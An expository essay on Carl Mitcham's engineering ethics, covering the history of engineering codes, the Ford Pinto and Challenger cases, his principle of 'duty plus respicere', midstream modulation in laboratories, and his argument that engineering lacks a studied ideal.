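# Carl Mitcham's engineering ethics and philosophy of engineering

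## Engineering codes, moral theories and the textbook with Duval

Carl Mitcham (born 1941) is an American philosopher of technology and professor emeritus at the Colorado School of Mines who has argued that engineers owe more than competent work and obedience to their profession's rules. He co-edited an early anthology on the philosophy of technology with Robert Mackey in 1972 and helped found the Society for Philosophy and Technology in 1976. He came to engineering ethics through a long survey of how people have thought about technology. *Thinking through Technology* (1994) separates an engineering tradition, which takes technology's central place in human life for granted, from a humanities tradition concerned with its moral and cultural limits. Its final chapter turns to ethics. In *The Importance of Philosophy to Engineering* (1998), Mitcham argued that engineers need philosophy for their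 own purposes, because safety, risk and environmental protection raise questions that technical expertise alone cannot settle. His textbook with R. Shannon Duval appeared in 2000.

Engineering ethics is the study of what engineers owe to employers, clients, users and the public. Engineers have had rules of conduct since the 1800s, but the philosopher Michael Davis, in *Ethics and Engineering*, dates the philosophical study of these rules to the 1970s. The encyclopedia article *Engineering Ethics* connects the growth of the field to a series of disasters and scandals, including the Ford Pinto and the crash of a DC-10 airliner near Paris in 1974. Accreditation also helped the field grow. In 1985 the Accreditation Board for Engineering and Technology (ABET), which accredits American engineering degrees, decided to require students to have some understanding of ethics, so teachers needed books.

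### From the client to the public

A code of ethics is a professional society's written statement of its members' duties. Codes are often worded like statutes, but Luegenbiehl and Davis (1986) observe in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* that the societies rarely enforce them. An engineer who breaks the code will probably not be expelled, and most American engineers have no licence to lose. Luegenbiehl and Davis therefore treat codes as moral rules that guide conscience and public judgment.

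Luegenbiehl and Davis prefer to explain why a code of ethics binds engineers by treating it as a contract between professionals, who can serve a shared ideal better by cooperating and who settle the terms in writing. Nobody has to sign the contract, because on Davis's account a person takes on the code by claiming to be an engineer. Another explanation is that engineers were imitating lawyers and doctors, but then it is odd that they copied the American Bar Association's code and not its licensing or enforcement. A third is that the code is a bargain with society, in which engineers accept restraint in exchange for income and prestige. However, the early codes gave a great deal of room to how engineers treat one another, which is of little interest to society.

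That is a claim about role responsibility, the duties a person has because of their job or profession. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished it from causal responsibility (having brought something about), liability (having to answer for it in law) and capacity (being able to understand and control what one does). The trade magazine *Design World* illustrates the idea with parenthood, which creates duties to feed, house and educate a child that other adults do not share. Unlike parents, engineers have professional societies that periodically rewrite their duties and have changed them substantially.

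In March 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code that made protecting the client or employer the engineer's "first professional obligation". It also required engineers to make every effort to remedy dangerous defects and to bring them to the attention of the client or employer. Their duty to the public was mainly to educate it, and they were to keep technical disputes out of the newspapers. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a code in September 1914 with six prohibitions, including ones against taking undisclosed payments, undercutting a colleague's fees and boastful advertising. None of them mentions public safety. By 1915 every major American engineering society had a code.

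In 1924 the American Association of Engineers told its members that each should "regard his duty to the public welfare as paramount to all other obligations", although the usual account, which *Engineering Ethics* follows, has these loyalties lasting until 1974. The association hoped to include engineers of every kind, but Luegenbiehl and Davis judge that the early attempts at reform achieved little. The eight major engineering organizations did not agree on a code until 1947, when they all adopted or assented to that of the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD). Lockhart (1987), in *Engineers as Social Activists*, contrasts the older wording, that engineers should have "due regard" for the public's life and health, with the ECPD's 1974 revision, which seemed to put service to society first and derive duties to particular clients from it.

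The 1977 version requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public". Loyalty remains in the fourth canon, which requires engineers to act for employers and clients as "faithful agents or trustees". The change since 1912 is clearest in the accompanying guidelines. An engineer overruled on a matter of public danger must still tell the employer, but must now also notify "other proper authority" as appropriate, which may be outside the firm.

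According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), most American codes now treat public health and safety as the most fundamental duty, and nearly all include a provision on disclosing concerns to authorities. About a third give guidance on sustainability or the environment. There has been less work than one might expect on what this "paramount" duty requires day to day. *Engineering Ethics* notes that discussion has centred on whistle-blowing, which usually begins when something has gone wrong or is about to.

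Mitcham's own account of the change, in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*, is based on an essay he published in 1987 and starts with how much power engineers had. The first engineers built and operated engines of war and, like other soldiers, obeyed orders. Civil engineering did not change this at first, because civil engineers made small contributions to large projects. But as engineers grew more numerous and powerful, they clashed with their superiors in what the historian Edwin Layton called the revolt of the engineers. Some then claimed responsibility for nearly everything. Henry Goslee Prout, a former military engineer, told an audience at Cornell in 1906 that engineers would guide humanity forward. The technocracy movement later wanted engineers, more than politicians, to hold political power, but this ambition failed. Mitcham dates the lasting shift from private to public loyalty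 to the Second World War. Afterwards, engineers debated more limited duties to themselves, their employers and the public.

His date fits the 1947 code better than the texts on either side of it. The 1924 code is too early, and the decisive wording came almost thirty years after the war. Perhaps engineers were debating the change before their codes recorded it. Mitcham also explains the change, arguing that engineers must answer for more as they become able to do more. He later developed this idea into the principle of duty plus respicere, under which engineers must fulfil the duties of their role and also take more into account.

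### What the textbook covers

The contents list of Mitcham and Duval's *Engineering Ethics* (2000) begins with the question of whether ethics is relative, rather than with codes, and presents both relativism and absolutism as temptations. A relativist holds that moral claims are true only for a person or a culture, while an absolutist holds that some moral rules apply everywhere without exception. A later heading, "The Truths of Absolutism and Relativism", suggests that Mitcham and Duval wanted to keep something from each. This order makes sense for engineering students, who may arrive thinking that ethics, unlike physics, is only opinion, and would then have no reason to take a code seriously.

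The book next discusses the usefulness of codes, with a "What If?" exercise comparing them with technical standards. It gives codes a modest place, since a code can require an engineer to put safety first without explaining why or specifying how much safety is enough. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, an online teaching chapter, likewise warns students that codes list many professional obligations but not all of them. The book therefore moves from doing what is right, to deciding which action is right when duties conflict, and then to using ethical theory to reflect on why it is right.

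Mitcham and Duval introduce the moral theories through "the structure of human action". The connection is probably that every action involves a person who acts, the act itself and its consequences, and each of the main theories gives priority to one of these.

Consequentialism holds that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any available alternative. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures outcomes by human welfare. Deontology holds that duties, or the respect owed to persons, forbid some acts even when the total result would be better. In virtue ethics, the guide to action is what a person of good character would do, someone who is honest, brave and practically wise.

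### The Ford Pinto under three theories

The Pinto was a subcompact car that Ford sold in North America from 1970 to 1980. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it and start a fire. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) alleged that Ford had delayed cheap improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed they were not worth the cost. The magazine printed the figures separately in *11 vs Burn Death* (1977).

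| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of changing cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **about $137 million** |

The memo's sums concerned fuel leakage from cars that had turned over, not the Pinto's rear tank. The heading above its benefits and costs refers to the static rollover test of a federal safety standard. The sums covered 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, while the magazine itself counted a little over two million Pintos on the road. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz led the reassessment of the case in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), but the older reading has lasted in classrooms. A teaching text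 from AGSM, an Australian business school, presents the same sums as the basis for Ford's decision not to modify the Pinto.

Mitcham and Duval place the Pinto case directly after consequential theory. The analysis below is independent of theirs and applies all three theories to the case.

*Consequentialism.* A consequentialist who accepts the memo's figures will leave the vehicles as they are, because the costs exceed the benefits by nearly three to one. But the theory doesn't require accepting those figures. With everything else unchanged, the benefits exceed the costs if a death is valued at more than about $690,000, or if the modification costs less than about $4 a vehicle. The result depends largely on the value assigned to a life. AGSM gives part of the breakdown of that value, which totals $200,725 and includes $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral. A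 consequentialist can accept cost-benefit analysis and still object that this breakdown leaves out most of what is bad about burning to death.

*Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley 2005) collects mixed evidence from Schwartz on the car's safety. According to figures that went uncontested at trial, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars in operation, against 7.3 for subcompacts and compacts generally. Its overall fatality rate was 8.7 per cent below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7 per cent below in 1976. For rear-end collisions with fire, however, a later Ford analysis found a rate of 2.74 for the Pinto and 2.24 for other compacts. Schwartz warned against relying on that comparison because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, whose tank was not at the back, and Pintos built after Ford had improved the design. So the Pinto was an ordinary small car overall, but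 probably more vulnerable than most in rear-end collisions. Whether a consequentialist should condemn Ford depends on what it would have cost to remove that weakness, which cannot be determined from the rollover memo.

*Deontology.* The popular objection to the memo was deontological. It held that nobody may put a price on a life and then let people burn because the price is too low. Stated that broadly, it condemns every carmaker, since any car could be made safer at a higher price. Courts did not adopt that rule either. Two weeks before the best-known Pinto lawsuit went to the jury in California, the state's supreme court set out a standard for design defects that, in Schwartz's reading, encouraged manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits.

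The narrower charge that buyers did not consent to the danger is harder to answer. People who buy a small car accept some extra danger, but they can consent only to dangers they know about, and few buyers could have known how the Pinto's fuel tank would behave when struck from behind. *Engineering Ethics* reports a similar division over risk in general: engineers tend to ask whether benefits outweigh harms, while representatives of the public ask about informed consent and the fair distribution of risk. If Ford's engineers knew of a specific and avoidable hazard, they had a duty to warn buyers or fix it, even if the car's benefits outweighed its harms. The codes give less help with the case than textbooks tend to assume. The Pinto went on sale in 1970, when engineers worked under the "due regard" clause, and the clause that students now apply to the case came four years later.

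In *virtue ethics*, the question is what an honest and courageous engineer would have done at Ford with the knowledge available at the time. An honest engineer would have reported bad crash tests without softening them. Danley notes that the Pinto failed rear-impact fuel tests that a rival, the Chevrolet Vega, passed, so there were bad results to report. Courage would have meant pressing the point with managers who had a price and a launch date to meet. Practical wisdom would have included knowing which of a cheap car's many compromises were worth contesting. Harley Copp, a former Ford engineering executive, later told Schwartz that he had been a major source for the *Mother Jones* story, which looks like courage, though it came years after the car went on sale. The theory is weak at reaching verdicts because they depend on what particular people saw and thought, and most of that is lost.

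Under these theories, the memo matters much less than its fame suggests. The complaint that remains after the correction is that Ford sold cars with a known weakness to buyers who had not been told about it. In 1978, under pressure from the federal safety regulator, Ford recalled the affected cars, about 1.4 million by the regulator's estimate, and agreed to make three simple changes, fitting a longer filler pipe, a new seal on the fuel cap and a plastic shield for the tank.

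### Psychology, organizations and a new engineering ethics

All three theories describe a person making a decision. *Pinto "Madness" as a Flawed Landmark Narrative* (Lee and Ermann, 1999) uses original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. Lee and Ermann see the Pinto as a routine outcome of work done in separate organizational units. If they are right, better moral reasoning by any one engineer might have changed little, and the second half of Mitcham and Duval's book matters more than its theory chapter.

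The textbook turns first to the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who described six stages of moral development, from avoiding punishment, through seeking others' approval and respecting law, to following universal principles. The psychologist Carol Gilligan replied that his scale undervalued a different moral voice that attends to relationships and the needs of particular people. The ethics of care grew from her reply, and the textbook presents it alongside Kohlberg's theory under the heading "Two Moral Voices".

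The chapters on institutions then contrast "going along to get along" with "loyal opposition", meaning dissent by someone who remains committed to the organization. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how close the two can be. On the night of 27 January 1986, as Luegenbiehl and Davis tell it, Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at the contractor Morton Thiokol, had already recommended against a launch in near-freezing weather because the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail. His superior asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded the next morning, killing all seven astronauts. Lund had judged correctly and said so, but he lacked a reason to keep acting as an engineer when his employer asked him to act as a manager. Luegenbiehl and Davis look for that kind of reason in a code.

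Mitcham and Duval also bring the ethics of care into the workplace, pairing it with "win-win solutions", before they turn to styles of management. Their last heading is "Globalization, Deorganization, and a New Engineering Ethics". Both developments expose a weakness in the codes. National societies wrote the American codes, and the clauses on loyalty assume a reasonably settled employer or client. An engineer on a short contract in another country may have no stable firm to be loyal to and no obvious authority to notify, and may work among people who expect payments or gifts that the codes at home forbid.

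## Duty plus respicere: the obligation to take more into account

When a code gives no clear instruction, an engineer still has to decide what deserves attention. Mitcham addressed this by proposing a "duty plus respicere" in *Engineering Design Research and Social Responsibility* (1994), which the anthology *Technology and Values* reprinted in 1997. "Duty" covers the engineer's role responsibility, and the "plus" is whatever deserves attention beyond it. The Latin verb *respicere*, the root of the English word "respect", means to look back at something or have regard for it.

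Mitcham's encyclopedia article *Responsibility* explains "duty plus *respicere*" as including more in one's "circumspection", or looking around before acting. "Responsibility" comes from *respondere*, to answer, which suggests being called to account after the event. *Respicere* means to look again, which an engineer can do while the design can still be changed.

Mitcham continued to use the idea, although the essay has had a modest readership. PhilArchive, an index of philosophical writing, lists eleven works that cite it, on subjects including infrastructure and automated vehicles. In a 2021 review of Mitcham's 2020 collection, *Steps toward a Philosophy of Engineering*, Mody identifies "plus respicere" as the theme of the whole book. Mody's summary also includes the point that engineers should acknowledge the limits of technical knowledge.

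### From power to responsibility

The reasoning goes back to "Responsibility and Technology: The Expanding Relationship", the 1987 essay on which the encyclopedia article is based. Mitcham reworked it again for BBVA OpenMind's *Technology and the Burden of Responsibility*. He noticed that traditional moral philosophy hardly used the word "responsibility". The English noun is only about three hundred years old, and he thinks it became important because technology kept raising problems that older moral terms did not cover.

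Mitcham draws part of his evidence from the law. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a mill owner, Rylands, liable after water from his reservoir escaped through an abandoned shaft and flooded the mine of his neighbour, Fletcher, even though Rylands had not known about the shaft. (Mitcham reverses the two names.) In 1963 the Supreme Court of California held that manufacturers must pay for injuries from defective products whether or not they had been careless. Mitcham connects this growth in liability with products whose effects are increasingly hard for users to judge.

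Mitcham finds a similar change in the workshop. Artisans who faithfully followed a craft tradition could not meet the needs of industry, but inventors could not simply build whatever they pleased either. For example, Thomas Edison built a vote-counting machine for a legislature, then learned that the legislature did not want it. He resolved to ask people what they wanted before inventing anything else for them. The story shows that taking more into account is useful, but Edison's lesson was about customers and did not depend on any idea of duty.

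The moral part of the argument owes more to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that responsibility depends on power and knowledge. People once had little of either, so they could leave distant consequences to fate. Because modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, Jonas concluded that care for humanity's future had become an overriding duty. Mitcham also cites John Ladd, who argued that medical technology had made doctors so dependent on technical services that an ethics of roles no longer covered their moral problems and should be replaced by an ethics of power.

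### The argument from models

A second argument begins with how engineers work. An engineering model is a simplified description of a design problem that keeps some factors and leaves others out. The argument has four premises:

1. Engineers design by means of models, and every model leaves something out.
2. The finished product acts on its whole surroundings, including whatever the model left out.
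3. The people who live with the product did not choose what to leave out. Engineers chose for them.
4. Anyone who simplifies a problem on other people's behalf owes them a second look at what the simplification removed.

It follows that engineers owe the public this second look even when they have met every requirement of their role.

Mitcham's writing supports the first premise directly. In *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham (2006) write that engineers "routinely exclude broader considerations" to keep their thinking manageable, citing Mitcham's 1994 work. They add that engineering education largely depends on this exclusion. The third and fourth premises are a reconstruction. In the BBVA OpenMind essay, Mitcham bases the duty on growing power and describes design as taking in more than craft did, which is almost the opposite of the exclusion described in the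 2006 paper. A potter or mason responded to what hand and eye could detect, while a modern engineer calculates forces and chemical compositions that nobody can feel. He argues that moral conduct must likewise become more conscious and take in more than direct experience.

The two descriptions are compatible. A model of a bridge includes stresses that no medieval mason could have calculated, but it may leave out a ferryman whom the mason might have known by name and whom the bridge will put out of work.

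Mitcham's argument from power and the argument from models place the duty on different people. If the duty comes from power, it falls heavily on the designer of a nuclear reactor and lightly on someone installing a village pump, whereas both have it if it comes from simplifying on behalf of others. The argument from models also explains better why engineers in particular have the duty, since Mitcham's argument from power applies to many other people too. He asks whether all citizens of a technological society have become engineers "in some sense", and applies the same reasoning to having children, choosing food and defining death.

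*Models in Engineering Design as Decision-Making Aids* (2022) complicates the first premise by arguing that engineering models, as well as representing things, mainly serve to help people make decisions. Leaving something out is therefore not a fault in itself. A chart of a pump's performance can omit village politics if the only decision is which pump to buy. The omission becomes a problem when someone relies on the chart to decide whether the village should have a pump at all.

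Margolin and Buchanan report in *Descubriendo el diseño* (1993) that at a small conference in Chicago in November 1990, Mitcham argued for keeping design and ethics separate. Design consists in its own activity, he said, and truth and morality come to it from outside. Tony Fry, a cultural theorist from Sydney, called instead for a "sacred design" essential to human survival, and the disagreement set off a passionate debate. Mitcham's chapter in the book that followed, *Discovering Design*, is titled "Ethics into Design", which also suggests that ethics has to be brought in. His position fits the later principle of duty plus respicere well, because if design contained its own moral standard, designing well would be enough and engineers would not need a further duty to take more into account.

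### An illustration: the village pump

In an invented case, an engineer chooses a pump for a village of 250 people who each need 20 litres of water a day, or 5,000 litres in total. A pump that delivers 20 litres a minute supplies this in 250 minutes, a little over four hours, so it meets the demand.

The aquifer, however, refills by only 4,000 litres a day, 1,000 less than the village takes out. If the usable reserve is a million litres, it will run out in 1,000 days, less than three years after the pump starts.

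The engineer's arithmetic was correct, but the model included demand and flow and left out the refill rate. An engineer who looks again finds that rate and sees that the village has three choices. The aquifer can support 200 people at 20 litres each or all 250 at 16, or the village can look for another source.

Checking the refill rate is arguably already part of a competent water engineer's ordinary duty. Considerations that were once extra often become standard checks, and the "plus" then covers what those checks leave out. The engineer might ask whether other villages draw on the same aquifer, whether a reliable well will attract more people and cattle, who will repair the pump in ten years, and, if there is enough water for only 200 people, who decides which 50 go without. Each answer can raise further questions, and the principle does not specify when the engineer may stop.

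The pump example also helps distinguish Mitcham's principle from the familiar duties to blow the whistle and to dissent. A whistleblower already knows of a danger, but nobody in this example does yet. An engineer who measures the refill rate and persuades a willing client to find a second source has followed the principle without dissenting.

The principle also does not require engineers to maximize good consequences. A consequentialist would compare the total benefits of each plan, and might choose full rations now if a pipeline were due in two years. Duty plus respicere requires the engineer to consider the refill rate and matters that a total can hide, such as whether the villagers have agreed to the risk, but it does not rank the plans.

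Precaution also differs from the duty to take more into account, because it treats serious uncertainty as a reason for restraint. A cautious regulator might forbid pumping until someone had measured the aquifer. Taking more into account could instead justify a larger pump, if the aquifer turned out to refill faster than expected.

### How far must an engineer look?

Mitcham ends *Responsibility* by asking whether people can bear the burden that science and technology now place on them. He writes that it is prudent not to take on too much responsibility or give too much to others, because doing so invites failure. He adds that the exact limits are hard to determine in advance, and he leaves the question open.

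His account of technology makes the difficulty worse. Mitcham doubts that computers used in medical diagnosis or missile defence take responsibility away from human beings, as some people worry. Doctors in the early nineteenth century did not have to answer for the many obscure diseases that their successors can diagnose, and the computers call for greater responsibility in design. On this view, every new ability adds to what people must consider. The American engineer Frank Collins took a much narrower view in 1973. He held that engineers have no general responsibility for technology, only special responsibilities, which they exercise in their daily work, through their technical societies and by bringing their expertise to public debate.

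Mitcham could best reply by adding a rule for stopping. Engineers should keep looking as long as a finding could plausibly change the design and the time and money needed are small compared with the harm they might miss. Under this rule, they should measure the refill rate, since that figure alone could overturn the plan, but they probably need not spend ten years studying the region's cattle trade. The rule is imperfect, because applying it requires some idea of what a search might find, and the worst omissions are often things nobody thought of. But it allows people to blame engineers for not searching without blaming them for everything they fail to find.

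### One engineer among many

Few engineers see a whole project. A firm might choose the village's pump while a hydrologist studies the aquifer, a charity selects the village and a ministry issues the permit. They could all do their jobs properly without anyone comparing the 5,000 litres leaving the aquifer with the 4,000 entering it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for it. Division of labour also makes Mitcham's demand look unfair, since an engineer who works on one component may lack the information and authority to consider much else.

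*Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* (Davis, 2010) gives the most useful reply. Davis examines seven arguments that technology prevents anyone from holding engineers responsible, including the argument from many hands. He finds that each wrongly assumes that the facts of a situation settle who is responsible, when people can also take responsibility by choice. The law already makes some people liable for harm that was not their fault. Davis also points out that we blame a bystander who could easily have saved a drowning child and did nothing, even though the bystander did not cause the death.

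The pump engineer can therefore take on the job of asking for the refill rate, however the work was divided, but it does not follow that she must. Davis says he is not judging whether engineers have taken on too much responsibility or too little.

Davis's reply also fits Mitcham's view less well than it may seem, because Davis thinks engineers' responsibility is largely what they make it as a profession, while Mitcham thinks it grows with their power whether they agree to it or not. Davis also rejects Ladd's idea that moral responsibility, as the concern of people for people, is separate from ordinary kinds of responsibility. He says such concern amounts to a set of tasks, such as taking people into account when acting. If he is right, engineers could add "respicere" to their list of duties, and the "plus" in "duty plus respicere" would be unnecessary. Mitcham's best answer is probably that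 the list would itself be a kind of model and would leave something out.

### Individuals and arrangements

Richard Devon of Pennsylvania State University thinks that engineering ethics has concentrated too much on individuals. His *Towards a Social Ethics of Technology* proposes a "social ethics" that studies the different ways people can organize a decision, and the moral advantages and disadvantages of each. He traces many of the disasters in ethics textbooks to poor project management. The walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed after a bad design change that nobody had checked. At the time of the Bhopal disaster, Union Carbide's global oversight depended on the word of one regional manager. Devon argues that studying only individuals may exaggerate how much freedom they have to act well.

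Devon's most awkward case for Mitcham is the DC-10. Dan Applegate, an engineer at a subcontractor, set out his concerns about the aircraft in a memo. Devon notes that engineers at subcontractors had no legal means of taking such concerns to the federal regulator. Applegate had taken more into account, as Mitcham would want, but doing so did not prevent the crash near Paris in 1974.

Devon offers social ethics as a complement to individual ethics. One of the two values he recommends is "cognizance", an obligation to understand a technology's implications as fully as possible, which is close to Mitcham's principle. Devon objects to moral judgments made in "reparable" ignorance. The word suggests that engineers must remedy only the ignorance they can, a limit Mitcham does not state. The other value is "inclusion", bringing the right people into the decision. A villager who had watched the old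 well drop every dry season could have raised the problem of the aquifer without any calculation.

Good arrangements depend on people who look beyond their instructions, because somebody has to notice that a design change went unchecked before an organization can introduce a check. Devon describes one version of social ethics in which a good process is enough to produce good results. That seems too hopeful, since a village could hold a fair and open vote for a pump and still run out of water.

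### Midstream modulation in the laboratory

Mitcham later helped develop an arrangement meant to broaden what researchers consider while they work. Fisher and colleagues divide the development of a technology into three stages. Upstream, governments and other funders decide which research to authorize. Midstream, scientists and engineers decide how to carry it out. Downstream, people decide whether to adopt the results, and regulators may step in. Efforts to influence technology have concentrated on the first and last stages, but upstream decisions often come before anyone can know what a technology will do, and by the downstream stage it is often too late to change it much. Midstream, researchers are getting results and still have choices to make.

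"Midstream modulation" means adjusting research already under way in light of broader social considerations, while respecting its practical constraints. The idea of modulation comes from the Dutch scholar Arie Rip, who doubted that anyone could simply direct technological change from above. Fisher and colleagues think outside influences already shape laboratory decisions, often without researchers noticing. Once researchers notice these influences, they can adjust their work deliberately and perhaps direct it towards a chosen goal. Fisher and colleagues expect chances to raise awareness to be much more common than chances to change a technology's course.

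Erik Fisher and the engineer Roop Mahajan tested the approach in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado at Boulder. Fisher's poster *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research* lists Mitcham and Mahajan as advisers. For twelve weeks, an "embedded humanist" met three graduate researchers in nanoscale engineering to discuss their decisions. Fisher's slides, published by the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes at Arizona State University, break each decision into four parts: the opportunity and how the researcher framed it, the considerations that limited or helped the work, the alternatives the researcher could see, and the outcome. The aim was to make decisions more transparent by asking whether they could be otherwise.

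The study aimed only to make the researchers aware that they could change their decisions, not to get them to do so. According to the project's page, *nanotechnology and society*, social influences affected engineering decisions, and the researchers came to see that they could adjust their choices accordingly. The discussions added value to the research without hampering it. One of the three researchers changed several decisions as a result.

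Three graduate students in a university laboratory can show that the method is possible, but not how often it would work, especially in a company with a product to deliver. CSPO's annual report on a follow-up programme calls the results of Fisher's 33-month laboratory study "preliminary evidence", which the programme was meant to test more widely. The twelve-week trial also examined how researchers make decisions, rather than which social concerns ought to count, so it provides little evidence that wider regard leads to better technology. It is more useful as evidence against the fear that an engineer who takes more into account will never finish anything, because the students' research continued while they considered the decisions in front of them, with someone else there to ask the questions.

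## Whether engineering has an ideal comparable to health or justice

An engineer who takes more into account still needs some idea of what the work is for, or she cannot tell which of her findings should change the design. Mitcham thinks engineers' training gives them little help with this. He had been working towards that criticism since the 1990s, and it is central to *Steps toward a Philosophy of Engineering*.

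The book collects essays, some co-authored, from about thirty years of work on the philosophy of engineering, the study of what engineering is, what engineers know and what their work is for. The bookseller Book Curl lists fourteen essays in three parts, which move from engineering in general, through ethics and design, to politics. Its list puts "Science, Technology, Engineering, and the Military" twelfth, but that essay comes first in the printed book. Book Curl probably copied an earlier plan.

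Mody, a historian of technology, wrote that nobody had done more than Mitcham to bring engineering to philosophy's attention, and he recommended the whole book for graduate and advanced undergraduate courses. He also found it repetitive, poorly copyedited and prone to abrupt changes of subject. Several chapters end in what he calls "strange codas", one of them about President Truman's fondness for Hegel. He thought the field was still too new for a systematic overview.

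### Why engineers might need philosophy

In his 1998 essay "The Importance of Philosophy to Engineering", Mitcham gives three reasons for engineers to study philosophy, one of which is self-defence. Since the 1960s, critics had accused engineers of building weapons that could destroy civilization, blighting cities with transport systems and flooding the world with useless products. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger traced such failures to an attitude that reduces nature to a stock of resources. Engineers need to understand these charges to answer them, and some had already tried to do so. Friedrich Dessauer, the inventor of deep-penetration X-ray therapy, developed a philosophy of invention in dialogue with Heidegger and others. Samuel Florman, a New York civil engineer, defended engineering as meaningful in itself, apart from what it produces. But self-defence is a limited motive,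 because it gives engineers no reason to take the criticism seriously once they can rebut it.

Mitcham's next reason is help with professional ethics, for which he relies on the accreditation board, ABET. At the time, ABET required at least half a year of humanities and social sciences, alongside a year of mathematics and basic science and a year and a half of engineering topics. ABET said the half year was needed to make engineers aware of their social responsibilities. Mitcham noticed that ABET's definition of engineering design no longer mentioned benefit to humanity and required only that a design meet "desired needs" or a "stated objective". Without some training in how to judge objectives, he argued, engineers would be hired guns, who could serve their profession equally well by designing concentration camps or clean chemical plants. He found support in the work of Louis Bucciarelli,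 an engineer who had studied other engineers at work. Bucciarelli reported that engineering students learn to avoid "philosophical" diversions, yet he concluded that the important question about design is what people mean by a better design.

The last reason, self-understanding, is the most ambitious and the least well supported. Mitcham calls engineers "the unacknowledged philosophers of the postmodern world" because they build the conditions of life that philosophers discuss, and he ends by claiming that engineering is philosophy. But people can change how millions of others live without examining the change. Mitcham partly concedes this when he complains that engineers have stayed silent about what they do. The inadequacy argument concerns only their silence about purpose.

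*Comparing Approaches to the Philosophy of Engineering* (Mitcham and Mackey, 2010) describes six approaches: describing engineering as people experience it (phenomenology), doubting that it is any one thing (postmodernism), clarifying its concepts (analytic philosophy), studying how people use its words (linguistic philosophy), connecting it with social reform (pragmatism), and building on Aristotle (Thomism). Mitcham and Mackey want philosophers to use all six. They concede that religion, art and science raise philosophical puzzles on their own, whereas philosophers of engineering sometimes seem to look for problems that nobody else discusses. The question of engineering's purpose, however, may well arise from engineering itself.

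### Use and convenience

In 1828 the British engineer Thomas Tredgold drafted a definition of engineering for the charter of the Institution of Civil Engineers. He called it the art of directing the great sources of power in nature for human "use and convenience". Engineering students spend years studying these sources of power and how to direct them. Tredgold's definition does not specify what counts as use or convenience, or whose should come first.

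In reply to questions from Michelfelder, McCarthy and Goldberg in *Philosophy and Engineering* (2013), Mitcham suggested that Tredgold was drawing on David Hume and other Scottish Enlightenment philosophers. Hume had explained much of morality by what people find useful or agreeable, so an educated reader in 1828 might have recognized a theory of value behind Tredgold's phrase. If Mitcham is right, engineers went on using the phrase after they had forgotten the theory.

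Later definitions set a higher standard than Tredgold's. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* describes engineers as working "for the benefit of humankind". Mitcham's 1998 essay attributes this wording to Tredgold and places it in the eighteenth century, although its own endnote gives Tredgold's original wording and date. A car makes a short journey convenient but may leave its driver less healthy, so its designer could meet Tredgold's definition but not the *Britannica*'s. Modern codes, which impose a paramount duty to protect public safety, health and welfare, are more demanding still.

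### The inadequacy argument

Mitcham presented the argument in London in November 2008, under the title "The Philosophical Weakness of Engineering as a Profession". His abstract, in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Workshop on Philosophy & Engineering* (2008), contrasts strong professions with weak ones. Medicine and law are strong because they have ideal goals that are well embedded in their curriculum and practice. The military and business are weak, either because they have no such goals or because they teach too little of the relevant knowledge. Engineering, he argued, has more in common with the weak professions, though he admitted that he partly meant to provoke. A paper in *The Monist* the following year used the word "inadequacy" instead of "weakness". The argument has five premises:

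1. Medicine aims at health and law at justice, and both are good in themselves.
2. Doctors and lawyers study the ideal of their profession as part of their training.
3. Engineering aims at use and convenience or, in the modern codes, at public safety, health and welfare.
4. Engineers do not study what use, convenience or welfare consists of.
5. Members of a profession can justify its ends from their own professional knowledge only if they study those ends.

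It follows that engineers cannot use their engineering knowledge to justify the ends of engineering, however well they achieve those ends. The fifth premise is a reconstruction, but the conclusion depends on something like it.

The complaint in the 2008 abstract could mean either that engineering has no ideal or that it has one but neglects it. An engineer can answer the first complaint by quoting almost any code of ethics. The second is harder to dismiss, and it is how Mody understands the book. In his summary, every definition of engineering has something to do with the social good, yet the technical curriculum includes almost no critical understanding of what that good is or how to contribute to it.

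### Do doctors and lawyers study their ideals?

Medical students learn in great detail what a healthy heart or kidney does, but they probably spend much less time on what makes a condition a disease, or on how much pain a longer life is worth. Law students mostly study law, and can learn the rules of contract thoroughly without asking whether they are just. David Goldberg, an engineer known for his work on genetic algorithms, co-chaired the workshop and later published a reply to Mitcham. He is blunter about practice, writing that doctors treat disease and neglect nutrition and exercise, which earn them less, and that lawyers often pursue whoever has the most money, regardless of who is liable.

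The contrast with medicine survives some of these objections. A cardiologist who knows how a normal heart works already knows part of what health is, whereas an engineer can know that a pump delivers 5,000 litres a day without knowing whether the village is better off. Van de Poel and Kroes (2006), in *Technology and Normativity*, report a similar view from the philosopher Lotte Asveld, who asked whether the medical rule of informed consent could work for technology. She held that health is less controversial than human welfare, and more internal to medicine than welfare is to technology. Law is a weaker example for Mitcham, because people disagree about justice at least as much as they do about welfare.

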